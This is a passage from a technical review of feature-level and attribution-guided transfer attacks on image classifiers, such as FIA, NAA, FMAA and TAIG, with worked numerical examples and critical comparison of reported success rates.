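The FIA paper does not solve this problem. Wang, Guo and colleagues picked a few middle layers for each surrogate and chose among them based on empirical results. They settled on conv3_3 in VGG-16, Mixed_5b in Inception-v3, Conv_4a in Inception-ResNet-v2 and the end of the second block in ResNet-152. An attacker in a true transfer attack has no results on the victim to consult, so the published success rates are probably somewhat optimistic. *NAT* also calls the choice of layer critical and dependent on the surrogate, and *Season* (2026) lists it among the drawbacks of FIA and similar attacks.

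Huang and colleagues proposed a rule that uses only the surrogate. They run ILA once for each candidate layer and, after each run, divide the size of the feature change at every layer by the size of the change the original adversarial image caused there. For suitable candidates this ratio has a visible peak, and they pick the latest candidate layer that still produces one. A peak means that ILA found a disturbance the original attack had missed, and a late layer makes the linear approximation more accurate.

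They tested the rule with four networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, using MI-FGSM for the original attack. For three of the four surrogates, the rule picked the best layer for every victim. For the fourth, GoogLeNet, it picked layer 9 although layer 3 was better, but the gap was at most 1.3 points of accuracy. With a different original attack, the Carlini–Wagner method, the gap reached 7.3 points on one victim. The rule is therefore a good guide for ILA on small images. It would need a separate test for FIA, since a different depth could work better with FIA's fixed weights.

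A fair evaluation could also choose the layer on one group of networks and report success on another. This fits the zero-query setting, because the attacker can own several models. Zhou and colleagues tuned TAP's settings on a separate set of 1,000 images, which guards against overfitting to the test images but not to the test networks.

Middle layers are not best for every method that works inside the network. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (2024), an attack that adds random noise to the features worked best in shallow layers for seven of eight surrogates, and in the first layer for all four convolutional ones. The noise serves to vary the input, much as random resizing does, so the attack does not need features that separate the classes.

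Attacking one layer may also be the wrong choice when the victim reuses only part of the surrogate. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) studies victims built on openly available pretrained networks and finds that distorting all the layers gives the strongest attack. Such a victim may take features from only certain layers, so damage at one middle layer may not affect its output. But Naseer and colleagues saw no notable gain from adding layers to NRDM. Their victims had separate weights and processed the altered image from the first layer to the last.

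## Better estimates of which features matter

FIA takes its weights from gradients, which can be zero even for a feature that matters a lot to the classifier. Most later attacks in this family, like FIA, lower a weighted sum of activations inside the surrogate, but each tries to correct a particular error in the weights.

### When the gradient is zero

The gradient can be zero for a feature that matters, a problem usually called saturation. Suppose the class score depends on a feature $u$ as $F(u) = \min(u, 1)$, and $u = 2$ in the image under attack. The gradient there is 0 because the score stops rising at $u = 1$, yet removing the feature would lower the score from 1 to 0. Integrating the gradient from $u = 0$ to $u = 2$ recovers the whole score of 1, because the gradient is 1 up to $u = 1$ and 0 after that. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses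 the same function, written as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, to argue that a plain gradient is a poor measure of importance.

Saturation does harm when it changes the weights relative to each other. Shrinking them all by the same factor would make no difference, since the attack uses only the sign of the final pixel gradient. For example, if $F = \min(u,1) + 0.2v$ and $u = v = 2$, the score is 1.4 and the gradient is (0, 0.2). An attack with these weights targets only $v$, which contributes 0.4 to the score, and ignores $u$, which contributes 1. This mistake may matter more on the victim than on the surrogate. The surrogate's score won't fall until $u$ drops below 1, but the score of a victim whose response to $u$ levels off at 3 would fall as soon as $u$ did.

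The remedy from Sundararajan and colleagues is integrated gradients. It needs a baseline image $b$ that stands for the absence of any signal, usually a black one, and it follows the straight line from $b$ to the image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

The integral is the average gradient for colour value $i$ as the picture brightens from black to full strength. Multiplying it by the total change in that value gives the value's share of the score. The shares have a property called completeness:

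$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(b)$$

This holds because the gradients along the line, multiplied by the changes in the colour values, add up to the change in $F$. In the example, with a baseline of (0, 0), $u$ receives 2 × 0.5 = 1 and $v$ receives 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which sum to 1.4. In practice the attacker approximates the integral by averaging over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues report that this usually takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

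FIA's masked copies offer some protection against saturation because they move the image away from where the gradient is zero, but they may not move it far enough. If $u$ is proportional to the number of pixels left in the image, dropping 30% of them lowers $u$ from 2 to 1.4, where the gradient is still 0.

### The Neuron Attribution-based Attack

*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argues that saturation distorts FIA's weights. It introduces the Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA), which applies integrated gradients to a middle layer instead of the pixels.

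Let $a_j(x)$ be the activation of neuron $j$ in the chosen layer, where a neuron is one position in one feature map, and let $x_\alpha = b + \alpha(x-b)$ be a point on the line from the black image. The neuron's share of the score is

$$A_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}(x_\alpha)\; \frac{d a_j(x_\alpha)}{d\alpha}\; d\alpha$$

The left-hand factor measures how the score responds to the neuron, and the right-hand factor measures how fast the neuron's activation changes as the picture brightens. The shares of all the neurons in the layer sum to $F(x) - F(b)$, whichever layer the attacker picks. Zhang and colleagues treat this sum as the score itself, since a black image should score close to zero.

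They write the right-hand factor as a sum of derivatives over all the pixels, which would take a separate gradient computation for every neuron, or nearly a million at each point on the line. To avoid this, they assume that the two factors are uncorrelated along the line. The average of a product then equals the product of the averages, and the share splits in two:

$$A_j \approx \big(a_j(x) - a_j(b)\big)\, W_j, \qquad W_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\big(b + \tfrac{m}{n}(x-b)\big)$$

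One backward pass per point now gives the weights of all the neurons at once.

Zhang and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that one factor depends on the layers above and the other on the layers below. This argument is weak because both factors depend on the same image and can change together. Suppose a neuron's activation rises from 0 to 2 in the first half of the line and then stays there, and the score is $\min(a_j, 1)$. The neuron's true share is 1, but the gradient is 1 only for the first quarter of the line and 0 after that, so $W_j = 0.25$ and the estimate is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The estimate therefore violates completeness, which was the reason for choosing integrated gradients.

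The assumption may not be necessary to save computation. The right-hand factor is a rate of change along the line, so the attacker could estimate it by subtracting the neuron's activations at two neighbouring points, with no extra gradients. The approximation does provide a fixed weight that multiplies the activation, which an attack needs because the activation changes at every step. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the assumption improves transfer, since an estimate that ties the lower layers closely to the surrogate's upper layers would overfit. They offer the transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 as partial support, but testing this explanation would require comparing NAA with an attack that uses the full shares.

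### Positive and negative shares

A neuron with a positive share supports the correct class, and one with a negative share counts against it. NAA can treat them differently. It minimises

$$L_{\text{NAA}}(x') = \sum_{A_j \ge 0} p(A_j) \;-\; \gamma \sum_{A_j < 0} q(-A_j)$$

where $A_j$ is now the share computed from the altered image's activations and the fixed weights. The number $\gamma$ sets how much the negative shares count. The functions $p$ and $q$ can emphasise large or small shares. If two neurons have shares of 4 and −1 and $\gamma = 1$, the loss is 4 − 1 = 3 with linear functions and 16 − 1 = 15 with squares, which makes the larger share matter more.

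When Zhang and colleagues varied these settings, $\gamma = 1$ gave the best transfer. They also tried logarithms, square roots, squares and exponentials, and found that linear functions did best. They conclude that the attack should treat all shares equally, whatever their sign or size. With these settings, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{NAA}}(x') = \sum_j W_j\, a_j(x') - \text{constant}$$

The black image's activations are part of the constant and don't affect any step, so the loss is FIA's with $W_j$ in place of the aggregate gradient. The points on the line are copies of the picture at 1/30 of its brightness, 2/30 and so on. The main difference between the two attacks is therefore that FIA averages gradients over 30 masked copies and NAA over 30 dimmed ones. Zhang and colleagues say their implementation follows SmoothGrad, which suggests that they also add noise to the copies, although their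 printed algorithm doesn't include any. The scale-invariant method also uses dimmed copies, but it averages the gradient with respect to the pixels.

The two attacks are so similar that comparing them mostly isolates the effect of the copies. The table gives average attack success rates in per cent, calculated from the rates Zhang and colleagues report for each victim. The ordinary victims are the three other networks used as surrogates. The remaining five are adversarially trained, which means their training data included adversarial images.

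| Surrogate | FIA, ordinary victims | NAA, ordinary victims | FIA, adversarially trained | NAA, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 78.0 | 81.5 | 39.4 | 51.4 |
| Inception-v4 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 37.4 | 47.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 59.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.0 | 84.8 | 47.9 | 60.7 |

NAA beats FIA on every pair, but the average gain against ordinary victims is only about 3 points, with a range of 0.8 to 5.5. The gain would probably be larger if saturation were a serious fault in FIA's weights. Against adversarially trained victims, the gain is more than three times as large, and the saturation argument gives no reason to expect that difference. Part of it may come from FIA's settings. The FIA paper found that dropping about 10% of the pixels works best against defended networks, but its standard rate is 30%, and Zhang and colleagues took their settings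 from that paper.

Two other ablations match earlier findings about FIA. Attacks succeeded more often with more points on the line, but Zhang and colleagues used 30 to limit computation. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, attacks on middle layers transferred best, although those on deeper layers fooled the surrogate more often.

### Leaving the straight line

Integrated gradients follow a straight line from the baseline to the image, but any smooth path between them gives shares that add up to the change in the model's output, and different paths can give very different shares. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so it gets all the credit. If the path raises $x_1$ to 1 before raising $x_2$, the function stays at 0 until $x_2$ starts to increase, so $x_2$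 gets all the credit. Averaging over both orders gives each a half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers seems somewhat subjective.

Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line as the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give other conditions that only this method satisfies. These arguments concern how to explain one function fairly, and none of them implies that the resulting weights will suit a second network.

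Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *DANAA*, replace the line with a path that the surrogate's own gradient helps to shape. The path starts at the original image, and each step is

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + r \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F(x_t)\big) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma)\big\}$$

with $r = 0.0025$ and random noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.25$. The attack adds up the layer's gradients at the points along the way and uses the totals as weights.

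The noise in each step is about 100 times larger than the part that follows the gradient, so the path is mostly a random walk around the image. Because the path also stays within the perturbation budget, a feature at $u = 2$ may never get back below 1, so the path can't undo saturation the way a path from a black image can. The shares along the path add up to the difference in score between the original image and a noisy neighbour, which is not the quantity that NAA divides among the neurons.

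Even so, DANAA did better than NAA in every pairing of a surrogate with an ordinary victim. The gain was 4.0 points on average, and 7.1 points against adversarially trained networks. Jin and colleagues tested four step sizes from 0.00025 to 0.25, and 0.0025 was best for nearly all models. They also varied the noise from 0.2 to 0.4. More noise tended to help against ordinary victims and hurt against adversarially trained ones. They did not set the gradient part to zero or try a straight path with the same noise, so the ablations can't show whether the gain comes from the shape of the path or from averaging over noisy copies. But noisy copies did much worse than masked ones when Wang, Guo and colleagues tried them in FIA, so if noise is the explanation, the amount must matter a lot.

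### Hiding whole parts of the object

Gradients can also mislead without saturation. Suppose a network recognises a dog by its ears or its muzzle, whichever is clearer, so that the score is $\max(a_1, a_2)$. If the ears give an activation of 5 and the muzzle 4, the gradient is (1, 0). An attack that weights features by this gradient can erase the ears completely and still leave a score of 4.

NAA has the same problem here. Dimming the picture lowers both activations in proportion, so the ears' activation stays higher at every brightness and the muzzle never receives any weight. Dropping single pixels at random is not much better, because it removes about the same share of pixels from the ears and the muzzle. But when a mask covers the ears, the score depends on the muzzle alone, so the gradient gives the muzzle weight. Averaging over many such masks gives both features some weight.

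*Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Random Patch* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2022) presents the Random Patch Attack (RPA), which alters copies of the image patch by patch to bring out the features that belong to the object. These features then steer the perturbation towards the object's regions. Zhang, Tan and colleagues report average gains over the best earlier attacks of 2.9 points against ordinary networks, 4.7 against defended ones and 4.6 against vision transformers. The gain on transformers might arise because they process images in patches, which could make them more vulnerable to a patch-shaped disturbance even if RPA's estimates of which features matter were no better.

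SAFER, a later attack by Luo and colleagues, keeps FIA's loss but changes the copies. When they combined it with three different techniques for varying the input, it beat the best competing feature-level attack by 3.9, 3.0 and 2.8 points. These gains are close to RPA's, and to NAA's against ordinary victims. Changing the copies seems to reliably add a few points.

### Weights that go out of date

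FIA and NAA compute their weights before the first step and never change them, although the image changes at every step. In the dog example, the muzzle becomes decisive once the attack has weakened the ears, but the fixed weights still emphasize the ears.

He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack*, update the weights as the attack proceeds. Their Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack (FMAA) applies the idea of MI-FGSM to the weights:

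$$\beta_{t+1} = \lambda\, \beta_t + \frac{G_t}{\|G_t\|_1}$$

$G_t$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's activations, averaged over 30 masked copies of the current altered image. The attack then takes a step that lowers the activations weighted by $\beta_{t+1}$. A separate momentum term smooths the pixel steps as before. (He and colleagues define $G_t$ with the classification loss. Taken literally, lowering that weighted sum would make the surrogate more confident, so they presumably use the gradient of the class score, as FIA does.)

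FMAA needs the averaging and the memory because without them it would recompute the same weights that ordinary backpropagation uses and follow the plain gradient of the class score at every step. It therefore has to balance keeping its weights up to date against turning back into an ordinary attack.

Its setting of $\lambda = 1.1$ gives older gradients more weight, because any $\lambda$ greater than 1 makes the contribution of each past gradient grow over time. By the tenth step, the gradient from the original image counts $1.1^9 \approx 2.4$ times as much as the newest one. This fits Zhu and colleagues' worry that recomputed weights depend more and more on the surrogate, but fits less well with He and colleagues' own argument that the weights must keep up with the changing image.

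With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, FMAA's success rate was 7.9 to 12.5 points higher than FIA's on eight other networks. With VGG-16 the average gain was only 1.7 points, but FIA already succeeded about 96% of the time there. FMAA needs about 310 gradient computations, compared with 40 for FIA, because it uses 30 new copies of the image at each of its ten steps. It also drops pixels at different rates from FIA, removing 40% before the first step and 10% before each later one. Separating the effect of the momentum from the effects of these differences would require running FIA with 300 copies and the same drop rates.

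### How much to trust the reported gains

Papers on these attacks usually rerun the earlier methods, and results for the same method differ between papers. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, that four groups report for attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4.

| Reported by | MI-FGSM | FIA | NAA | FMAA | DANAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (FIA) | 41.6 | 83.5 | | | |
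| Zhang and colleagues (NAA) | 41.1 | 83.2 | 85.0 | | |
| He and colleagues (FMAA) | 42.5 | 80.2 | | 90.7 | |
| Jin and colleagues (DANAA) | 41.9 | 79.1 | 83.0 | | 86.8 |

The figures for MI-FGSM are within 1.4 points of each other, so the images and the victim can't differ much in difficulty. The figures for FIA vary by 4.4 points, which is more than twice NAA's lead over FIA on this pair and slightly more than DANAA's lead over NAA.

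Some disagreements are larger. From Inception-v4 to Inception-v3, FIA reaches 84.1% in the NAA paper and 74.6% in the DANAA paper. DANAA reaches 86.8%, which is 12.2 points above the DANAA paper's figure for FIA but only 2.7 above the NAA paper's. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, FDA fools the surrogate itself 89.1% of the time according to Zhang and colleagues but only 26.2% according to Jin and colleagues. An attack with full access to a network should not do that badly, so something probably went wrong in Jin and colleagues' run. Gains of 2 or 3 points between papers in this family are therefore not good evidence that one estimate of importance is better than another. FMAA's gain of 10.5 points on this pair is harder to dismiss, although it came with the extra computation.

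### Features that only the surrogate uses

Neither FIA's masks nor any of the corrections so far can remove a feature that is truly important to the surrogate but absent from the victim. The feature's weight correctly reflects its importance to the surrogate but doesn't help the attack transfer.

Two later attacks address this in different ways. The Multi-Feature Attention Attack (MFAA), which Zheng, Ke and colleagues published in 2025, combines gradients from deep and shallow layers to guide the attack, so it depends less on the peculiarities of any one layer. This could help an attacker who has no victim model on which to test the choice of layer. But the layers all belong to the same surrogate. If the surrogate relies on a faint pattern that no other network has learned, several layers may contain traces of it, and combining them would still mark the pattern as important.

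In *Improving the transferability of adversarial examples through black-box feature attacks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to separate the features specific to the surrogate from those that transfer, so that their Black-box Feature Attack (BFA) can concentrate on the transferable ones.

Another example with invented numbers shows how such a separation could help. Suppose the gradient at one colour value is the sum of a shared part, 1, and a private part, −3. The total is −2, so the attack moves this value in the wrong direction for the victim.

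An imperfect separation can still be useful. If the attacker removes half of the private part, the total becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the step is still wrong. But at another colour value, where the private part contributes −1.5, removing half of it changes the total from −0.5 to 0.25 and corrects the step. Over a whole image, a better separation corrects more steps. Removing the shared part by mistake can also make a correct step wrong, as it would where the shared part contributes 1 and the private part −0.5.

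Separating shared features from private ones is difficult because the surrogate offers no direct evidence of what other networks have learned. In principle, an overfitted attack such as I-FGSM can provide indirect evidence. The features it disturbs most are good candidates for private ones, although they can't all be private, because I-FGSM sometimes transfers.

An experiment like that of Woerl and colleagues, who trained 30 copies of the same network, could check whether shared and private features have been separated correctly. For each copy, one would compute the pixel gradient due to the features classed as shared and the gradient due to those classed as private. If the classification is right, the shared-feature gradients should agree well between copies and the private-feature gradients should not. The comparison has to be made at the pixels because deep layers of separately trained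 networks have few individual neurons in common. BFA's high success rate in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues is weaker evidence, because an attack can transfer well for reasons unrelated to how it classifies features.

### Several steps in feature space

In the later *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), a group that includes three of BFA's four authors, address a different problem. They argue that feature-level attacks use their steps inefficiently. They find that changing the pixels many times has essentially the same effect on the features as taking one step along the direction of importance.

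For FIA, part of this follows from the loss, which is a weighted sum of activations with fixed weights. Its gradient with respect to the activations is therefore the same everywhere. If the weights were 0.8 and −0.6 and the attack could move the activations directly, ten steps of length 0.1 would each change them by (−0.08, 0.06), for a total of (−0.8, 0.6). One step of length 1 would give the same result, so the intermediate steps add no information about which features matter.

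The equivalence is only approximate when an attack changes pixels, because each colour value affects many activations at once and the attack can't move them independently. For example, FIA can make a change of (1, 2) because it lowers the weighted sum, even though the direction set by the weights is (−0.8, 0.6). Taking many pixel steps is still useful because the attack recomputes the relation between pixels and activations at each one, which one large step could not do. With fixed weights, though, every step is meant to lower the same weighted sum. This argument does not cover FMAA, whose weights change from step to step.

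P2FA perturbs the activations of a chosen layer directly, rather than through the pixels. It changes them several times, guided by feature importance, and then searches for an image that produces the changed activations. Several steps can differ from one long step only if the direction changes between them, which requires a new estimate of importance. Computing that estimate takes little compute because it needs only the layers above the chosen one.

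For the dog with activations of 5 for the ears and 4 for the muzzle, re-estimating the weights during the attack lowers the surrogate's score further. With fixed weights, a total change of 4 goes entirely into the ears and gives (1, 4), which leaves the score at 4. If the attacker instead makes two changes of 2 and re-estimates the weights in between, the first lowers the ears to 3 and the second lowers the muzzle to 2, so the score falls to 3. Whether this helps transfer depends on the victim. The score of a victim that relies only on the muzzle drops to 2 instead of staying at 4, but the score of one that relies only on the ears drops to 3 instead of 1. Spreading the change therefore helps an attacker who doesn't know which of the two the victim uses, because the worst result is a score of 3 instead of 4.

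Returning to the pixels is the hard part. In general form, the inversion looks for

$$\min_{x'} \; \big\|f_k(x') - a^*\big\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $a^*$ stands for the changed activations. Usually no image will match them exactly. The layer that FIA attacks in VGG-16 has 802,816 activations, but the image has only 150,528 colour values, so most combinations of activations don't correspond to any image, let alone one within the budget. The inversion has to settle for something close.

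The image that best matches the changed activations is not always the most damaging one. Suppose the weights are again 0.8 and −0.6, the changed activations are (1, 1), and the attack can reach two images, one with activations (3, 1) and the other with (1, 4). The first is closer, at a distance of 2 compared with 3. But its weighted sum is 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8, while the second image's is 0.8 − 2.4 = −1.6, which is far worse for the correct class. A plain squared distance therefore brings back some of the weakness of NRDM, which also ignores whether an activation supports the class. Weighting the distance by importance would reduce this problem.

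Liu and colleagues report better transfer than the best existing attacks and attribute this to the repeated changes in feature space. Applying the same inversion after a single long step of equal total length would test that explanation well. If this version transferred equally well, the improvement would come from the inversion rather than the repetition. A comparison with FMAA at equal computation would also be informative, because FMAA updates its weights during the attack while working entirely in pixel space.

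## Using the map directly on the pixels

An attacker can also apply a map to the perturbation itself, without changing the loss or using an internal layer. The map can determine which pixels to change, how far to move each one, or in which direction. The norm that limits the perturbation largely determines how much the first two uses can achieve.

### Masks and scaled steps

The simplest method multiplies each step by a map $M$ with values from 0 to 1:

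$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \, M \odot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\big)\big\}$$

If $M$ contains only zeros and ones, it is a mask that confines the perturbation to the pixels marked 1. An attacker could make one by setting the highest values in a Grad-CAM map to 1 and the rest to 0. (A mask can instead hide part of the image from the surrogate while the attacker computes the gradient, in which case every pixel can still change.) Values between 0 and 1 scale the step at each pixel. After ten steps of $\epsilon/10$, a pixel with $M = 0.3$ has moved by at most $0.3\epsilon$, so a fixed map gives each pixel a separate, smaller limit.

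The attacker has to multiply by the map after taking the sign of the gradient. If the multiplication comes first, a gradient of −2 becomes −1.8 where the map is 0.9 and −0.2 where it is 0.1. Both have the sign −1, so only zeros in the map have any effect. Momentum changes little, because a fixed map multiplies every term in a pixel's running total by the same factor.

I-FGS²M, an attack in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, scales the steps of I-FGSM by weights based on gradient size, which is close to the saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the scaling raised the average success rate over thirteen models from 27.7% to 31.4%. Adding momentum without the scaling raised it to 38.3%. Another attack, SMI-FGRM, rescales the gradient more smoothly and also averages it over several sampled points. It reached 53.9%, compared with 52.7% for VMI-FGSM, which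 uses nearby points without rescaling. Scaling by gradient size therefore seems to help a little, and perhaps less when the attack already averages over several points.

### Why the norm matters for a mask

The earlier first-order calculation shows when a mask can help. Suppose again that the surrogate's gradient is $g = (3, 2, -1, 1)$ and that a mask removes the last two values. If the victim's gradient is $h = (2, 1, 0, 0)$, those two values do not affect the victim's loss. Under a per-pixel limit of $\epsilon$, the loss rises by $3\epsilon$ with or without the mask, because the first two values already move as far as they can.

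A Euclidean budget works differently because all the values share it. The attacker moves a distance $\epsilon$ along $g$, and the victim's loss rises by

$$\epsilon \, \frac{g \cdot h}{\|g\|_2} = \epsilon \, \frac{8}{\sqrt{15}} \approx 2.07\epsilon$$

With the mask, the step follows $(3, 2, 0, 0)$, which has length $\sqrt{13}$, and the gain rises to $8\epsilon/\sqrt{13} \approx 2.22\epsilon$. The part of the budget that went to the last two values now goes to the first two.

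The table repeats the calculation for other victims, again with invented numbers. Gains are in units of $\epsilon$.

| Victim's gradient | Per-pixel limit, no mask | Per-pixel limit, mask | Euclidean budget, no mask | Euclidean budget, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 2.07 | 2.22 |
| (2, 1, −0.2, 0.2) | 3.4 | 3 | 2.17 | 2.22 |
| (2, 1, −1, 1) | 5 | 3 | 2.58 | 2.22 |
| (2, 1, 1, −1) | 1 | 3 | 1.55 | 2.22 |

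In the second row, the discarded changes help the attack slightly, so the mask hurts under the per-pixel limit. It still helps under the Euclidean budget because it keeps 95% of the gain in the victim's loss but only 93% of the gradient's length. Under a per-pixel limit, a mask improves transfer only if the discarded changes, taken together, lower the victim's loss, as in the last row. Otherwise, its benefit is a smaller and possibly less visible perturbation.

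Dong, Han and colleagues found that changes to the background are less useful than changes to the object. This finding fits the second row better than the last, because a less useful change can still help. It is therefore a weak argument for leaving the background unchanged under the usual max-norm budget.

An attacker can get around this by raising the limit on the pixels that remain. Keeping half of the values and doubling their limit raises the first row's gain from 3 to 6. If the mask keeps a fraction $r$ of the values and the limit rises to $\epsilon/r$, the attack improves whenever the kept values account for more than a fraction $r$ of the victim's gain. A random mask should leave the gain unchanged on average. But the attack then uses a larger budget under both norms. The largest change grows by a factor of $1/r$, and the Euclidean length grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{r}$ if every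 kept value moves to its limit.

### A test with and without a mask

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Centralized Perturbation*, tested a mask in this way and gave the masked attack a higher limit. They argue that confining the perturbation to regions of the picture is not enough to improve transfer, but they cite earlier attacks for this and do not test it. Their own mask selects frequencies. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the perturbation as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, in one brightness channel and two colour channels. The attack then multiplies each pattern's coefficient by 0 or 1 and transforms the result back into pixels.

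The attack derives its mask from the surrogate by applying the mask to the whole altered image after each step and adjusting it to raise the surrogate's classification loss. The mask keeps 90% of the brightness coefficients and 5% of those in each colour channel, or a third of all coefficients. To compensate, Wu, Tan and colleagues allow the masked attack three times the per-pixel limit of the unmasked one and describe the two budgets as equal.

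The method raised transfer by an average of 11.7 points across five gradient-only attacks. An ablation with ResNet-50 as the surrogate compared the learned mask with simpler ones. The table gives unweighted averages of the reported rates on six victims, in per cent. The low-frequency mask is fixed in advance and uses no information from the surrogate.

| Mask | MI-FGSM | SI-NI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
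| None | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Random, fixed | 31.4 | 34.5 |
| Random, new at each step | 31.7 | 28.5 |
| Low frequencies | 40.0 | 40.3 |
| Learned from the surrogate | 41.0 | 42.4 |

For MI-FGSM, average success with the random masks is within a point of success with no mask, as the calculation predicts if the random masks also had the tripled limit. Individual victims differ more, and the fixed random mask raised success by 9.1 points on VGG-11 but lowered it by 7.6 on ResNet-152. The prediction also fails for SI-NI-FGSM, where the same mask raised success by 6.7 points on average. It beat the unmasked SI-NI-FGSM attack on five of the six victims, which contradicts Wu, Tan and colleagues' conclusion that random masks cannot match even the unmasked attacks.

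The map contributes little here, because most of the improvement comes from keeping low frequencies at a higher limit. That step gains 8.0 and 12.4 points, while learning the mask from the surrogate adds only 1.0 and 2.1. The learned mask did slightly worse than the fixed one in three of four comparisons on ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. These victims are the least like ResNet-50, so they are where an attacker would most need the map to help.

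The ablation has no masked attack at the original limit, so it can't show whether a mask helps under an equal max-norm budget. It is consistent with the calculation, in that a mask can help when the attacker uses the saved budget on values that matter more.

### Whether a concentrated perturbation is less visible

If the limit on how much each pixel value can change stays the same, a mask makes the overall perturbation smaller. If it keeps a quarter of the pixels and every remaining value still changes by 16, the Euclidean length halves, from about 6,200 to 3,100 for a 224 by 224 image. But the largest change is still 16, and it is now on the object that people are most likely to look at.

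Raising the limit can make a masked perturbation longer than an unmasked one. The length is about 3,100 if every colour value changes by 8, but about 5,400 if a third of them change by 24. The same would hold for a mask on frequencies instead of pixels if the perturbation's energy were spread evenly over the frequencies.

Wu, Tan and colleagues say that their perturbation is noticeably smaller in magnitude and show example images. They rescaled the perturbations for display, which makes the sizes hard to judge, and they report no measure of image quality. Their tests of the colour channels suggest that improving transfer makes the perturbation more visible. Success rose steadily as the mask kept more of the brightness channel, but people notice changes in brightness more than changes in colour. Wu, Tan and colleagues chose the 90% share as a compromise.

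### Integrated gradients as the direction

A map with signs can set the direction of each change as well as its size. This gives it more scope under a max-norm budget, where a better direction can help at any pixel. The Transferable Attack based on Integrated Gradients (TAIG), by Huang and Kong (2022), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients*, replaces the gradient with the integrated-gradients map of the correct class's score:

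$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\mathrm{IG}(f_y, x_t)\big)\big\}$$

The minus sign is there because a positive share means the colour value supports the class. Huang and Kong argue that, because of completeness, an image whose map was zero everywhere would score no higher than a black one. They also expect networks trained for the same task to have similar maps, and illustrate this with one photograph and three networks.

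The sign function discards the size of each share, which is most of the information in the map. With a black baseline, each share is the colour value multiplied by its average gradient over dimmed copies of the picture. Suppose three colour values are 200, 100 and 0, with average gradients of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4. The shares are 100, −20 and 0, so the attack changes the values by $-\alpha$, $+\alpha$ and 0. The first share is five times as large in magnitude as the second, but both values move equally far. An attack on the averaged gradient alone would differ only at completely black values, which TAIG leaves unchanged because their share is zero. Huang and Kong recognise that the multiplication by the colour value drops out. TAIG therefore gets its direction from the same kind of averaging as the scale-invariant method, SI, and the importance scores themselves have almost no influence.

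The version above is TAIG-S, where S stands for the straight line from black to the image. A second version, TAIG-R, follows a random path with turning points

$$x_e = x_0 + \frac{e}{E}(x_E - x_0) + v$$

where $x_0$ is the black image, $x_E$ the current one, $E = 30$ the number of segments, and $v$ random noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The attack adds up the integrated gradients of the segments. On a scale from 0 to 1, a colour value of 0.6 brightens by 0.02 per segment, but with $\epsilon = 0.05$ the noise can shift it by up to 0.1 in either direction. Where the noise makes the value fall, the formula reverses the sign of that segment's gradient. Read literally, then, TAIG-R does more than average over noisy, dimmed copies.

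The direction TAIG produces is far from the surrogate's gradient. On ResNet-50, its signs matched those of the plain gradient for 68% of values with TAIG-S and 58% with TAIG-R, when chance would give about 50%. Both attacks still fooled the surrogate every time.

Huang and Kong tested transfer from ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet images that every network in the test classified correctly. The table gives average percentage success rates over five convolutional victims for three max-norm budgets on the scale from 0 to 1. LinBP, which uses no map, skips some of the surrogate's non-linear activations during the backward pass.

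| Attack | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Attention | 23.1 | 35.2 | 62.2 |
| SI | 27.0 | 44.8 | 67.0 |
| LinBP | 47.1 | 75.3 | 96.4 |
| TAIG-S | 31.7 | 52.1 | 77.2 |
| TAIG-R | 52.8 | 79.8 | 96.9 |

TAIG-S beats SI by 5 to 10 points but loses clearly to LinBP. Part of its lead over SI may come from using more computation. At a budget of 0.05, TAIG takes 50 steps with 30 gradients each, or 1,500 in total, while SI uses 250 and LinBP 300 in this comparison. TAIG-R uses as many gradients as TAIG-S, so its lead of 20 to 28 points over TAIG-S comes from the random path. This suggests that the straight-line map is not a good guide to shared features, since disturbing the path that defines it improves the attack.

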